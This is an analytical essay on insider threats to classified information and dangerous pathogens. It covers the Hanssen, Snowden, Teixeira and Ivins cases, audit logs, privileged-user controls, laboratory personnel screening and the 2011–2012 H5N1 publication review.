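Hanssen spied for Soviet and later Russian intelligence in three periods between 1979 and 2001. He gave them about 6,000 pages and 26 diskettes of classified material and received roughly $600,000 in cash and diamonds. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), he contributed to the execution of at least three people who were secretly helping the United States. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who also spied for Moscow, had betrayed some of the same people.

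Hanssen's jobs gave him unusually broad access. He spent years in a unit that analysed Soviet intelligence, where he saw details of the FBI's most sensitive sources. From 1995 he was the FBI's liaison at the State Department, an unsupervised job that took a few hours a day. It came with a computer connected to Automated Case Support, the database where FBI staff were supposed to file everything about their investigations.

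The database had access controls that let an agent restrict a case to the people working on it, or to the office that had opened it. Some kinds of case were invisible to users without permission, and the system alerted the agent in charge if one of them tried to gain access. The Webster Commission thought that these restrictions worked when staff used them properly, but many staff did not know about them. One specialist estimated that half the agents she supported had never heard of them until she explained them. About 500 of the documents that Hanssen opened should have had tighter restrictions, and much of the rest was open to almost anyone with an account. His ordinary permissions were enough, so he did not need to hack into the database. After his arrest, he said, "Any clerk in the Bureau could come up with stuff on that system."

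### The searches nobody checked

Hanssen also used the database to find out whether the FBI suspected him. He searched for his own name and address, the places where he left packages for the Russians, and the FBI's investigations of suspected spies. The system recorded all of these searches. Justice Department regulations required an audit function to catch such misuse, but the FBI reviewed the records only after an allegation, and no allegation led it to check Hanssen's. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that he had made thousands of searches for sensitive information he had no need to know.

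An auditor would probably have had an easy job, because while plenty of employees might look up their own names out of curiosity, hardly any innocent person would also look up the hiding places a spy was using. Checking for both should raise very few false alarms, whereas the polygraph in the National Research Council's example flags 200 innocent people for each spy it catches.

The case files also helped persuade Hanssen to start spying again. He had stopped in 1991, when the Soviet Union was collapsing and a new hunt for spies was beginning. In the spring of 1999 he came across the FBI's most important Russian espionage investigation and found that its suspect was a CIA officer. The spy the investigators were looking for was Hanssen, but they had the wrong man. The inspector general names this discovery and debt as the two reasons Hanssen contacted the Russians again that year. The agents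 had not meant to put the case in the database, and many of its documents got there through poor training and simple mistakes.

After the arrest, FBI staff used the logs to work out which files he had opened, and identified thousands. Logs that nobody reads at the time can still help an agency assess the damage later, if it keeps them. The FBI could not trace access to its paper files this way in the 1980s. When it learned in 1986 that the Soviet authorities had arrested its two best sources in the KGB, it set up a task force to find out how they had been exposed. Document controls were so poor, and staff had ignored need-to-know so often, that the task force could not establish who at the FBI had known about the two men. It therefore investigated none of the employees who did know. Even after failing to keep the secret, compartmentalisation would have helped by giving investigators a short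 list of people who knew it.

The experience of the FBI's New York office suggests that tighter compartments would also have reduced the losses. When the office tried out the database in 1995, it gave an intern an ordinary account and asked him to look for weaknesses. He got into several restricted files in an afternoon. New York's intelligence agents then generally refused to upload certain kinds of national security information, in defiance of FBI policy. The Washington office uploaded more, and Hanssen exposed many of its Russian sources. Only two New York sources were in danger, both because other offices had uploaded papers about them that New York had sent. The comparison is rough, since Hanssen had expert knowledge of the Washington office's programmes and might have done more damage there anyway. New York's caution also meant that an agent elsewhere with a related case could search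 the database and find nothing.

### What his colleagues noticed

Before Hanssen's arrest, the FBI's security programme was based on trust, according to the inspector general. In 25 years the FBI reinvestigated his background once, mainly by interviewing references he had named. It never asked him to take a polygraph test or disclose his finances. He felt safe enough to put some of the KGB's cash into a savings account in his own name, at a bank a block from FBI headquarters.

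FBI managers who worked on national security asked for random polygraph tests after the CIA's Aldrich Ames was exposed in 1994. Their superiors refused, largely for fear of false positives. That was a reasonable worry, and the Ames case gives little reason to think a polygraph would have caught Hanssen. Ames passed CIA polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991, while he was selling secrets to Moscow. Bank records were more useful. In 1992 a CIA investigator noticed that Ames had repeatedly deposited large sums of cash just after meeting a Soviet diplomat. Hanssen told the inspector general that meaningful financial disclosure would have deterred him more than any other measure. A convicted spy's opinion of what would have stopped him is weak evidence alone, but Ames's bank records support it.

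In the late 1980s, Hanssen's colleagues in the Soviet unit concluded that he was unfit to hold highly sensitive information and informally tried to keep it from him. Nobody recorded this, and he kept most of his access. In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor about unexplained cash in Hanssen's house, but the supervisor dismissed the report. While Hanssen worked at the State Department, technicians found a password-breaking program on his office computer. He claimed he had only wanted to connect a printer, and the FBI's security manager took no action.

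These incidents qualify the evidence that people judge one another poorly. People in laboratory studies do badly at telling whether a stranger is lying, but Hanssen's colleagues were reacting to things they had seen him do, and they were right that he was careless with secrets. However, the FBI had no office that collected such reports, so each person had only one piece of evidence and could usually think of an innocent explanation for it.

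The FBI identified Hanssen in late 2000 from information supplied by a Russian source. By then it had spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer but had never opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees.

### Repairs at the FBI

By mid-2003 the FBI had created a Security Division, added a polygraph to the background check it repeated every five years, and begun random polygraph tests. It had also promised a financial disclosure programme. Ken Senser, a CIA official who had moved to the FBI to work on security, installed safeguards meant to catch searches as blatant as Hanssen's, according to Time.

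The Justice Department's inspector general still called the database insecure. To audit access, the FBI relied on the agent in charge of each case to check afterwards who had opened the files. That agent may well notice a stranger, but the check is useless if the agent is the spy. All counterintelligence agents at headquarters could still open every case in their division. The FBI replied that technical changes would not be "a smart business decision", because a new system called Virtual Case File was due in December 2003.

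The FBI abandoned Virtual Case File in 2005 without ever replacing the old database. IT experts close to the project had described severe security weaknesses in the new system too, according to Route Fifty's *FBI relies on outdated security guides, sources say* (2005). In 2007 the inspector general checked again and found that the FBI had improved its computer security but still had not finished the work (GCN, 2007).

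### The case for sharing more widely

The FBI had also widened access to its old database in October 2001, less than eight months after Hanssen's arrest. Senior managers removed the automatic restrictions from 19 of the 33 kinds of case that had them, including international terrorism, and gave agents less than a day to ask for exceptions. They made the decision essentially without consulting the FBI's security staff, and it opened information from secret surveillance warrants to much of the organisation. The Webster Commission accepted that the change might be defensible but criticised how the FBI had made it. It also doubted that anyone could reverse the change, because staff might already have used the newly opened files in other cases.

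The managers had a real problem to solve, because agents investigating the attacks of 11 September 2001 had complained that the restrictions kept them out of files they needed. The national commission on the attacks found in 2004 that failures to share information before the attacks had been far more serious. The CIA knew early in 2000 that Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the future hijackers, was a suspected terrorist with a US visa, but it did not ask for him to be put on a watchlist until late August 2001. An FBI agent in New York then asked to join the search for him. FBI headquarters refused because staff there misunderstood the rules that separated intelligence work from criminal cases.

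That commission argued that need-to-know works only if someone can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. This is often impossible with terrorism, because a suspect's name might matter to any of thousands of police officers, border guards and agents. By contrast, few people need a weapon design, and their managers can usually name them beforehand, although the uranium stores at Oak Ridge show that even nuclear secrets can matter to someone nobody thought of. So the case for wider sharing is strong for intelligence about threats but much weaker for information that would itself help someone cause mass harm.

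Secrecy between agencies also helped Hanssen. The FBI did not keep the CIA's investigators informed about spy cases outside the CIA, including the case of Earl Pitts, an FBI agent who had also spied for Moscow. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that this undermined the search for the mole. If the CIA's investigators had known more, they might have pressed the FBI to consider its own staff.

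Wider sharing of classified information after 2001 is often blamed for the leaks that followed, and Chelsea Manning's case supports this. In 2010 Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks about 250,000 State Department cables. The department had put them on the military's secret network so that other agencies could use them more easily, though an analyst in Baghdad had no use for most of them. The department cut off that access after the leak.

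But compartments were already weak before 2001. In 1979, while still on a criminal squad, Hanssen spent hours reading Soviet espionage files in an unsupervised file room. Ames was surprised to find that he could read about double agents on a CIA computer, though his job did not require it. Wide sharing made bad leaks bigger by giving each person access to more material, but agencies had often failed to enforce need-to-know when they shared much less.

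### Executive Order 13587

President Obama signed Executive Order 13587 in October 2011 in response to Manning's leak. The order kept the policy of sharing classified information and added monitoring. Every agency with a classified network had to set up a programme to detect insider threats, name a senior official to run it and assess its own progress.

Standards issued in 2012 required agencies to monitor what users did on classified networks. Monitoring software records actions such as searches, copying and printing, and alerts analysts to behaviour the agency has specified. The analysts must also be able to consult personnel and security records. This would have helped with Hanssen, because different people knew about his searches, unexplained cash and earlier security violations. Each had a possible innocent explanation, but an office that knew about all of them would have had good reason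 to investigate.

Monitoring works badly if nobody knows what normal use looks like. In 2015 GAO found that only three of the six parts of the Defense Department it examined had established a baseline of normal activity. Monitoring also affects everyone on the network, including people with legitimate complaints. The order forbids agencies from using these programmes to deter or detect lawful whistleblowing, but an employee thinking of reporting misconduct may not want to rely on that.

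The order made the Secretary of Defense and the director of the NSA jointly responsible for technical safeguards on classified networks. Twenty months later, the NSA discovered one of the largest leaks in its history.

### Why administrators are hard to restrict

Edward Snowden worked for private contractors at an NSA site in Hawaii, at first as a system administrator. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) reports that he took about 1.5 million documents between August 2012 and May 2013, or roughly 5,000 a day. That daily average is almost as high as the total number of pages that Hanssen handed over in 22 years. Journalists have published only a small fraction of Snowden's documents.

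Formal vetting did not stop Snowden. A private company reinvestigated his background in 2011, and a government review later criticised the reinvestigation for leaving important questions unanswered. More careful vetting might still have passed him, since he had no history of working for a foreign power. He said he wanted the public to know about mass surveillance, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised one programme he revealed, the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Many people therefore regard him as a whistleblower. But under the NSA's controls, an administrator who wanted to sell the same files could have copied them just as easily.

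Need-to-know is meant to limit most staff to a small part of the files, but the access controls that enforce it do little to restrict system administrators. Administrators have to move files, back them up and repair damaged accounts across the whole system. On many systems, an account that can copy any file can also read it, even if the administrator has no reason to. Administrators may also be able to change other users' permissions or tamper with logs.

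Administrators are also harder to monitor. An analyst who copied thousands of files a day would stand out, but an administrator might do so during an ordinary backup. An agency can reduce the risk by dividing administrators' powers among several people, requiring a second person for sensitive steps, storing logs where administrators cannot alter them, or encrypting files and giving someone else the key. All of these measures slow down repairs, which matters to an agency whose networks support military operations.

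### What the NSA fixed

After the leak, the NSA began 40 security measures, together called Secure-the-Net, and its director wanted all 40 finished by June 2015. That month the NSA told Congress that 34 were complete. Congress then required the Defense Department's inspector general to check. The auditors chose seven measures that seemed especially important for controlling privileged users, who have more access than normal work requires, and visited four sites in 2016.

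| Measure | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| Divide administrators into tiers with different powers | Effective |
| Count the administrators and remove powers from those who did not need them | Effective |
| Require two people for access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly in place; some sensitive equipment was unlocked at three of the four sites |
| Make administrators prove their identity in two stages | Partly in place; some high-risk users were still exempt |
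| Monitor privileged users with software | Not effective; coverage was incomplete |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not effective; the number rose |
| Reduce the number of people allowed to move data on removable media | Not effective; the number rose |

The NSA's problems with the last two measures began with its records. Before Snowden's leak, it did not know how many privileged users it had. Officials told the auditors that they had kept the list by hand in a spreadsheet, which they no longer had. The list of people who could move data on removable media had become corrupted in the months before the leak. The agency withdrew privileges from some users, made them apply again and reported that the total had fallen. However, it could not support the earlier figure, and the number of privileged users then rose steadily. The NSA did remove some people's powers in 2013, but it did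 not shrink the whole privileged group, although FCW's *Watchdog* (2017), an article on the declassified audit, credits it with culling its administrators.

The two-person rule, which AI developers have since borrowed to protect their models, had a narrower effect at the NSA than its name suggests. The version that the auditors examined controlled entry to rooms full of computers. It would make it harder for one person to tamper with a server, but would not limit what an administrator did from an ordinary desk. The NSA meant to monitor that activity with software, but three years after the leak it had still not extended the monitoring to every privileged user.

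NSA officials argued that they had to act quickly and that nobody could eliminate the risk from insiders. They believed that several layers of defence had significantly reduced it, and called their progress a good news story. They also complained that the government's shift from need-to-know to "need to share" had changed how their systems had to work. The auditors accepted that the NSA had been under pressure but faulted it for having no overall plan. The NSA did not assess the risks to its networks until April 2016, after it had reported most of the measures complete. The audit examined only seven of the 40 measures, and censors removed much of the detail before publication, so the NSA may have done better on the others. But the NSA had given Congress too favourable an account of at least some of the seven.

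### Teixeira and the people who saw him

Jack Teixeira maintained computer systems for the 102nd Intelligence Wing on Cape Cod. The job gave him access to the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, a top-secret network that intelligence agencies share. Starting in 2022, he gave classified information, including reports about the war in Ukraine, to friends on Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, when he was 21, and a judge later sentenced him to 15 years in prison. Police in his home town had refused him a firearms permit because of remarks he had made at school, but he still received a top-secret clearance.

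The Air Force inspector general finished a report on Teixeira's unit in August 2023, and the Air Force published it that December. Nextgov's *USAF cracks down on 'need to know' violations in wake of Discord leaks* (2023) reports that the inspector general found many people in the unit had confused access to a classified system with a need to know what was on it. Teixeira needed access to the network to maintain it, and that access generally let him read intelligence about Ukraine that he had no need to read.

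According to Air Force memos that prosecutors later filed in court, a supervisor saw Teixeira taking notes on classified intelligence in September 2022 and told him to stop. In October a supervisor told him to stop looking into intelligence unrelated to his job, but in January 2023 a colleague saw him viewing such material again. Stars and Stripes (2023) reports that the inspector general found no evidence that his supervisors knew he was passing anything on. But some members of his unit didn't tell security officials everything they knew, partly because they feared an overreaction. The inspector general concluded that if they had, the leak would probably have ended several months earlier.

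Teixeira's unit had also made it less clear which intelligence was off limits to him by encouraging technicians to attend intelligence briefings, so that they would understand why their work mattered. At Los Alamos, Feynman's team had worked much faster once he told them what their calculations were for. But technicians can learn what a network is for without hearing top-secret intelligence, and the inspector general criticised the briefings for disclosing more than technicians needed to understand their work's purpose. The briefings also made staff less certain about when to challenge a colleague.

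The Air Force disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels. MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members in wake of Discord intel leak* (2023) reports that the wing's commander lost his post and that the Air Force gave the intelligence group's mission to other units. These penalties give supervisors elsewhere a reason to report concerns, since staying quiet now looks riskier than overreacting. The Defense Department also ordered tighter control of top-secret documents in 2023 and created an office to oversee user-activity monitoring across its networks.

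### Who has to act on the records

Logs helped investigators catch Teixeira. According to the FBI's affidavit, they showed that he had opened one of the leaked documents shortly before it appeared online. They also showed that on 6 April 2023, the day the leak became major news, he searched classified reports for the word "leak". Hanssen had checked on his pursuers in much the same way, and nobody noticed. In Teixeira's case, investigators examined the records promptly and arrested him a week after that search, but by then he had been sharing secrets for more than a year.

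A Russian source led the FBI to Hanssen, Snowden identified himself, and Teixeira's documents spread across public websites until journalists wrote about them. None of the three was first exposed by monitoring. That doesn't show that monitoring usually fails, because an insider it stops after ten documents will probably never become famous, and agencies seldom publish such successes.

The three cases support the claim that somebody independent has to act on the records, at least when the aim is to stop an insider early. Nobody read the records of Hanssen's searches. Teixeira's supervisors saw what he was doing, but they worked with him every day and had reasons to want a quiet solution. The FBI was similarly reluctant to look for a spy among its own people.

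Besides being independent, an auditor has to interpret the records correctly and be able to make somebody else act. The FBI was independent of the CIA but still spent years pursuing an innocent CIA officer. A joint team from the two agencies gathered compelling evidence against Ames, but its March 1993 report presented him as just one of 40 CIA employees with access to the lost operations. The FBI did not arrest him until February 1994.

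Auditing can also deter an insider who merely thinks somebody might read the records. Hanssen told the Webster Commission that he probably would not have made his searches if the FBI had been monitoring his computer, but he knew the FBI well enough to see that it was not. An agency that wants to deter experienced staff therefore has to follow up on what the records show often enough for them to hear about it.

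Security officials could have restricted Teixeira's access while they found out why he kept going back to the material, without accusing him of espionage. His supervisors had no proof that he was leaking, and they could not have had him arrested for reading too much.

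## The anthrax letters and personnel screening in laboratories

In September and October 2001, someone posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organisations. The spores killed five people and made 17 others ill. After years of investigation, the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked for two decades at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases in Maryland, mostly on anthrax vaccines. If the FBI was right, the attack came from inside a biodefence laboratory. A laboratory insider can take a living organism and grow more of it, unlike Hanssen, Snowden and Teixeira, who took documents.

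### The case against Ivins

The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) reports that genetic tests linked the spores in the letters to a flask that Ivins had prepared and looked after. In the weeks around the mailings, fourteen people could enter the rooms where he kept it. Door records showed that Ivins had spent less than nine hours there outside working hours between January and July 2001, then more than 31 hours in September alone. He was alone there on the nights before each mailing. Investigators found a legitimate reason for everyone else's late visits, but Ivins told them only that he had gone there to escape a difficult home life.

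No court tested this evidence, which was largely circumstantial. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment. His lawyer, quoted by The Washington Times (2008), said he was innocent. Several members of Congress doubted that he had acted alone, including Patrick Leahy, one of the two senators the sender had targeted.

The FBI had also asked the National Research Council to review its science. The council's committee concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from, and that the FBI had overstated the genetic link to the flask. emptywheel (2011), a blog on national security, quotes the committee's finding that even if the spores did derive from the flask, someone must have grown more from its contents before filling the letters. The committee also saw no scientific basis for estimating how much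 time or skill the work had taken. That weakens the prosecutors' argument that Ivins was one of very few people who could have done it. However, according to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011), the committee saw no classified material and offered no view on anyone's guilt.

Ivins therefore remains the probable sender, though nobody has proved it. His guilt matters less for judging the laboratory's controls, because he could work alone with the organism night after night, and the FBI was the first to ask him why.

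Investigators also had trouble deciding whom to trust. From 2002 the public knew that the FBI was interested in Steven Hatfill, another scientist who had worked at the institute. The FBI finally ruled him out because he had never had access to the rooms that held the flask, so the laboratory's access controls protected an innocent man. Meanwhile, Ivins was advising the FBI as an anthrax expert. When it collected samples of every laboratory's stocks for comparison, he supplied the ones from his own flask, and the Department of Justice later called them questionable.

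### What his records contained

In 2009 a federal judge authorised the Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel, nine specialists who were mostly psychiatrists, to study Ivins's sealed medical records. CBS News' *Panel*, an Associated Press report from March 2011, says the panel found that Ivins already had a long history of diagnosable mental illness when the institute hired him in 1980. The panel judged that this history would have disqualified him from a secret clearance, and therefore from access to anthrax, if the people screening him had known about it.

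Background investigators could have learned about Ivins's past fairly easily. He left his psychiatric history off his annual medical forms, but he named a psychiatrist he had seen about a year before he joined the institute, and he signed several waivers of medical privacy. The investigators never interviewed the psychiatrist or read her records. Over the years Ivins had told mental-health professionals about break-ins he had committed, and the Department of Justice says he twice burgled houses belonging to a student sorority he was obsessed with.

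The panel had the benefit of hindsight, its chairman had advised the FBI on the case, and it studied only one man. Other scientists may have had similar records and never hurt anybody, and the panel's work does not show how many of them the same standard would exclude. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), none of the panel's members believed that a "bioterrorist profile" exists. Their criticism of the background checks is more convincing, because telephoning a psychiatrist whom the applicant has named takes little effort and requires no theory of who becomes a terrorist.

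One of the panel's 14 recommendations, The Washington Times (2011) reports, was to require people who want a clearance to consent to the release of their medical records. This might have stopped Ivins, but it could also lead employees to avoid treatment or to tell their doctors less, which would make the records less useful.

### Why his colleagues did not report him

Ivins's co-workers had seen signs of trouble. The Lawrence Journal-World's August 2008 news report *Despite his demons, Ivins remained in high-security lab* describes one who complained that he was a "manic basket case" and another who remembered him weeping at his desk. In his last months at work, many of them noticed that he was deteriorating, and he once had a black eye from a drunken fall. They did not report it, which the panel blamed on their "complacency".

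Ivins's colleagues also knew that he juggled at children's parties and wrote clever poems for departing coworkers, so they could easily put his odd behaviour down to harmless eccentricity. He revealed his more dangerous side mainly to his psychiatrists. Colleagues who had known him for years therefore knew a lot about him, but little that would have helped them judge whether he was dangerous.

The Christian Science Monitor's *How did anthrax suspect Ivins keep security clearance?* (2008) suggests that co-workers and relatives may have been reluctant to report Ivins, and that the FBI may not have wanted to alert him by starting a formal review. Waiting was also risky because it left him with access to the strain used in the letters. The Army granted him a security clearance in September 2004, and he kept that access until November 2007, when the FBI searched his house.

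Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, who study nuclear security, collected similar failures in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014). One is the 1984 assassination of Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, by two of her bodyguards. They warn managers not to assume that serious insider problems happen only in other organisations, or that staff will interpret warning signs correctly. Someone who reports a colleague also risks a friendship, and perhaps the colleague's career, to prevent a disaster that will almost certainly not happen. Most people will wait for clearer evidence, as Teixeira's supervisors did.

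### Whether screening can predict misuse

Before the FBI accused Ivins, the United States had already tightened its rules on "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the government regulates as severe threats to people, animals or plants. Until 2001 the rules dealt mainly with shipping. Since then, anyone who wants unescorted access has also had to pass a security risk assessment, which checks federal databases for such things as serious convictions and links to terrorism. On mental health grounds, it disqualifies only people whom a court or similar authority has found mentally unfit or committed to an institution, so Ivins's voluntary treatment would not have barred him.

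After his death, some officials wanted laboratories to adopt personnel reliability programmes like those used for nuclear and chemical weapons. These can include psychological tests, polygraphs, drug tests and continuous monitoring. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, opposed a compulsory national programme in its 2009 report, *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents*. It found very little evidence that the extra tests could identify dangerous insiders. It also feared they would drive talented young researchers into other fields and might isolate those who stayed, which could make an insider attack more likely.

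The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) examined the tests in more detail. Psychological tests, like the polygraph, fail because malicious people are so rare. Honesty questionnaires can predict theft and poor work, but nobody had shown that they predict the kind of betrayal that worries security agencies. Studies of imprisoned terrorists found no more mental illness than in the general population. Wrongly rejecting a candidate also does more harm than usual in this field, because there may be few qualified replacements.

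Money troubles were also an unreliable sign. The council cited a study of about 170 American spies, in which money was the only motive for 74 per cent of those who began spying in the 1980s but 7 per cent of those who began after 1990. The second figure is one person, so the size of the fall means little. The council saw sudden unexplained wealth as a reason to look into an existing employee, which fits the Ames case, but could find no level of debt that should disqualify an applicant.

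Very few applicants failed the security risk assessment. By the council's count, the government had rejected 192 of 31,349, or about 0.6 per cent, and it later reversed 22 of those decisions on appeal. The NSABB took the low rate as evidence that laboratories were already screening out unsuitable people before they applied. The council pointed out that it could equally mean the test was too lenient. The council's reading is sounder, since nobody knew how many dangerous people had applied.

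Both bodies put more faith in the people working in the laboratories. The NSABB called for a "culture of responsibility", in which scientists and their managers watch for risks and hold one another to account. It said that many of the people it had consulted considered this the best defence against insiders, and that it would cost little. The board had rejected reliability programmes for lack of evidence that they catch insiders, but it offered no such evidence for a culture of responsibility. It had also received no briefing on how Ivins's employers had dealt with him. Two years later, the behavioural panel reported that his colleagues, on whom such a culture would depend, had noticed his decline and kept quiet.

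### Controls on people and controls on rooms

In 2010 President Obama ordered the government to grade select agents by risk, which the NSABB and the National Research Council had both favoured. Rules issued in 2012 put the most dangerous, including the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus, in a group called Tier 1. Laboratories that hold Tier 1 agents must assess each person's suitability before granting access, monitor it afterwards, and train staff to report concerns about themselves and their colleagues. The rules were a compromise, because each laboratory designs its own assessment instead of following a uniform national programme, which the NSABB had opposed.

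The federal rules also include controls that do not depend on anyone's character. The table compares these with the controls that do, and includes two common measures that the rules do not require. The last column assumes that Ivins sent the letters.

| Control | Required for Tier 1? | Likely effect on Ivins |
|---|---|---|
| Suitability assessment | Yes | Could have excluded him if someone had contacted his psychiatrist |
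| Reports by staff on themselves and colleagues | Yes | Probably little, since he hid his history and colleagues kept quiet |
| Approval for access outside working hours | Yes | Some, unless he had a standing approval |
| Barriers and intrusion alarms | Yes | None, because he was allowed in |
| Inventory of stored agents | Yes | Might have exposed poor records |
| Cameras | No | Could have deterred him if he expected someone to watch |
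| Working in pairs | No | Would have ended his nights alone |

The investigation of the letters produced some evidence for working in pairs. Ivins had sent spores from the same flask to a commercial laboratory in the Midwest, where 42 people had entered the room that held them. Investigators soon dismissed the laboratory as a likely source of the letters, partly because it billed its staff's time to contracts and no researcher was ever alone in the room. Employees had worked late on only four nights, with a different pair each night. The company worked this way for commercial reasons, but in effect it had a two-person rule.

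Scientists have not been keen to adopt a two-person rule, and the NSABB's public consultation in 2009 recorded a "general lack of support" for it. A second person adds to the cost of every experiment and may be exposed to the pathogen. The second person also has to understand what the first is doing. Ivins's two technicians regularly worked with him, but neither could tell investigators what the flask looked like. Someone who knows so little about the stocks could confirm that a colleague was in the room without noticing that he was using the wrong material.

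### Why counting stock works poorly

Ivins was supposed to record every withdrawal from the flask. Investigators later found 14 that he had not recorded before the mailings, and about 220 millilitres that his log did not account for. His records were too poor to show whether he diverted any of it, because some of the unrecorded withdrawals were ordinary transfers to other researchers and he had also made an arithmetic error.

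Even perfect inventory records might not have settled the matter. A nuclear site can weigh its uranium and investigate a shortfall, because uranium does not reproduce. As the NSABB points out, most select agents are living organisms, and a tiny sample can grow into a large quantity. A laboratory could therefore lose a dangerous amount of a pathogen without a noticeable change in its stock. Most of these organisms also occur in nature, so even perfect laboratory security would not cut off every source. Inventories are more useful for toxins, which do not reproduce.

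Inventories still help laboratories find forgotten material, and a laboratory can hardly restrict access to material it does not know it has. In 2009 Ivins's old institute stopped most of its research to count its stocks and found more than 9,000 vials that were not listed in its database. *The Vulnerability Scan, a Web Tool to Increase Institutional Biosecurity Resilience* (Meulenbelt, van Passel and colleagues, 2019) mentions a worse example from 2014, when US Food and Drug Administration staff preparing to move a laboratory found vials labelled as smallpox, a virus that only two laboratories in the world are supposed to hold.

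Counting is even less useful for computer files, because a copy leaves the original unchanged and, unlike a stolen organism, can be multiplied without skill or equipment. But copying usually involves a computer that can record it. The FBI could reconstruct which files Hanssen had opened, for example. Auditing files can therefore partly serve the purpose of a uranium inventory, provided that the thief cannot alter the log and does not just photograph the screen. A test tube has no such log, so the nearest equivalent for pathogens is a record of who was in the room and what they did there. This makes door records, cameras and a second person more useful than a count of vials.

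### Whether scientists think about misuse

A culture of responsibility only works if scientists think about misuse. To find out how often they do, Greene, Relman and Palmer surveyed people at a leading American university who directly manipulate DNA or RNA in living organisms, cells or viruses (*Unmet Expectations*, 2025). They invited 347 people in early 2022, and 183 replied. After discarding 56 responses from people who had rushed or failed attention checks, they had 127 left.

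Most of these participants answered questions about one randomly chosen risk: laboratory accidents, deliberate misuse of biological material, or the release of information that others could misuse. They said how often they considered this risk in their own laboratory and how often a typical scientist in their field should consider it. The table shows how many met the standard they set for others.

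| Risk | Students, postdocs and staff | Faculty |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory accidents | 4 of 19 | 3 of 6 |
| Deliberate misuse | 1 of 24 | 1 of 7 |
| Release of information | 4 of 22 | 4 of 6 |

Participants who were not faculty most often answered that they never, or almost never, considered deliberate misuse or the release of information. Yet 82 per cent of those asked about deliberate misuse agreed at least slightly that it was unofficially their responsibility to consider it. Only 13 per cent of participants had received any training on misuse, compared with 70 per cent for accidents, and most thought that career pressures discouraged scientists from spending time on these risks.

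The groups were small, and the survey does not directly test the policy on select agents. Only four participants worked at the second-highest level of biological containment and none at the highest, so many participants may have had little reason to worry about theft. The survey also included no question about whether they would report a colleague. Staff in high-containment laboratories get more security training and may well be more alert. Even so, the results suggest that feeling responsible does not reliably lead scientists to look for misuse, and the policy depends on them doing so.

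Greene and colleagues recommend training on deliberate misuse that makes clear whom to contact with a concern. They also suggest that faculty could set an example for junior researchers, since more faculty than junior researchers met their own standards. That would be a sensible way to reduce carelessness, but Ivins was the senior scientist in his laboratory, so the junior researchers would have been learning from him.

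## Institutional review of dual-use experiments

Screening staff and locking up samples do not stop an honest scientist from publishing a dangerous result. A journal article is available to readers whatever their intentions, and biologists build their careers on such articles. Someone therefore has to decide whether an experiment should go ahead and how much of it to publish. Institutional review is meant to keep that decision from depending entirely on the scientists who did the work or on an editor's impression of them.

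The best-known test of institutional review for dual-use experiments came in 2011, when the United States had a board to advise on such experiments but almost no rules for it to apply.

### Two papers on bird flu

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but often kills those it does infect. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) cites World Health Organization figures of 860 confirmed human cases since 2003, 454 of them fatal. The true death rate is probably lower than the 53 per cent among confirmed cases, because mild cases often go unnoticed.

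The H5N1 bird flu virus had not evolved to spread reliably from person to person. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made it contagious in a mammal. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, used a different kind of experiment and also found that the virus could become contagious in mammals. The US government had funded both projects.

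The NSABB, which had opposed a national reliability programme for laboratory staff in 2009, began its review in autumn 2011. By then the experiments were over, Fouchier had described his in public, and the journals *Science* and *Nature* had the manuscripts. In December the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Health officials and researchers with a good reason to see the details would get them separately. In January 2012 leading flu researchers voluntarily agreed to pause this kind of work for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

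The NSABB reversed itself at a meeting on 29 and 30 March 2012. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 for doing the same with Fouchier's. The board said that the revised papers did not seem to contain information that would immediately enable misuse, and that new evidence suggested the details could help health authorities watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. Fouchier had also made clear that his virus was less deadly to laboratory animals than early reports implied.

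Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained afterwards that officials had designed the agenda and chosen the speakers to produce this outcome. Outsiders can't easily test that, but the officials did work for the government that had paid for the experiments. The board also had fewer options than in December, when it could still recommend something between publishing everything and publishing nothing. By March that was no longer possible, and some of the 12 may have voted for full publication because they disliked it less than the alternative.

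### Why nobody produced a redacted version

The December plan needed an organisation to hold the missing details, decide who should see them, and deal with anyone who passed them on, but none had that job. Participants at a WHO meeting in Geneva in February 2012, mostly flu experts, concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly, and favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay. American officials also faced legal obstacles. A federal agency that held the details might have had to release them under the Freedom of Information Act, and export rules complicated sending them to the countries where H5N1 was killing people.

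US policy since 1985 has been to leave the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Lewis and colleagues explain that governments wanting to withhold exceptionally hazardous results must rely mainly on classification and export control, both of which critics consider unsuitable for biology. Classification would have been a poor fit for the results of Fouchier, a Dutch scientist who had already presented them in Malta. The Dutch government tried export control, requiring him to apply for a licence before sending his revised paper abroad. It granted the licence in April, and both papers were in print by the end of June.

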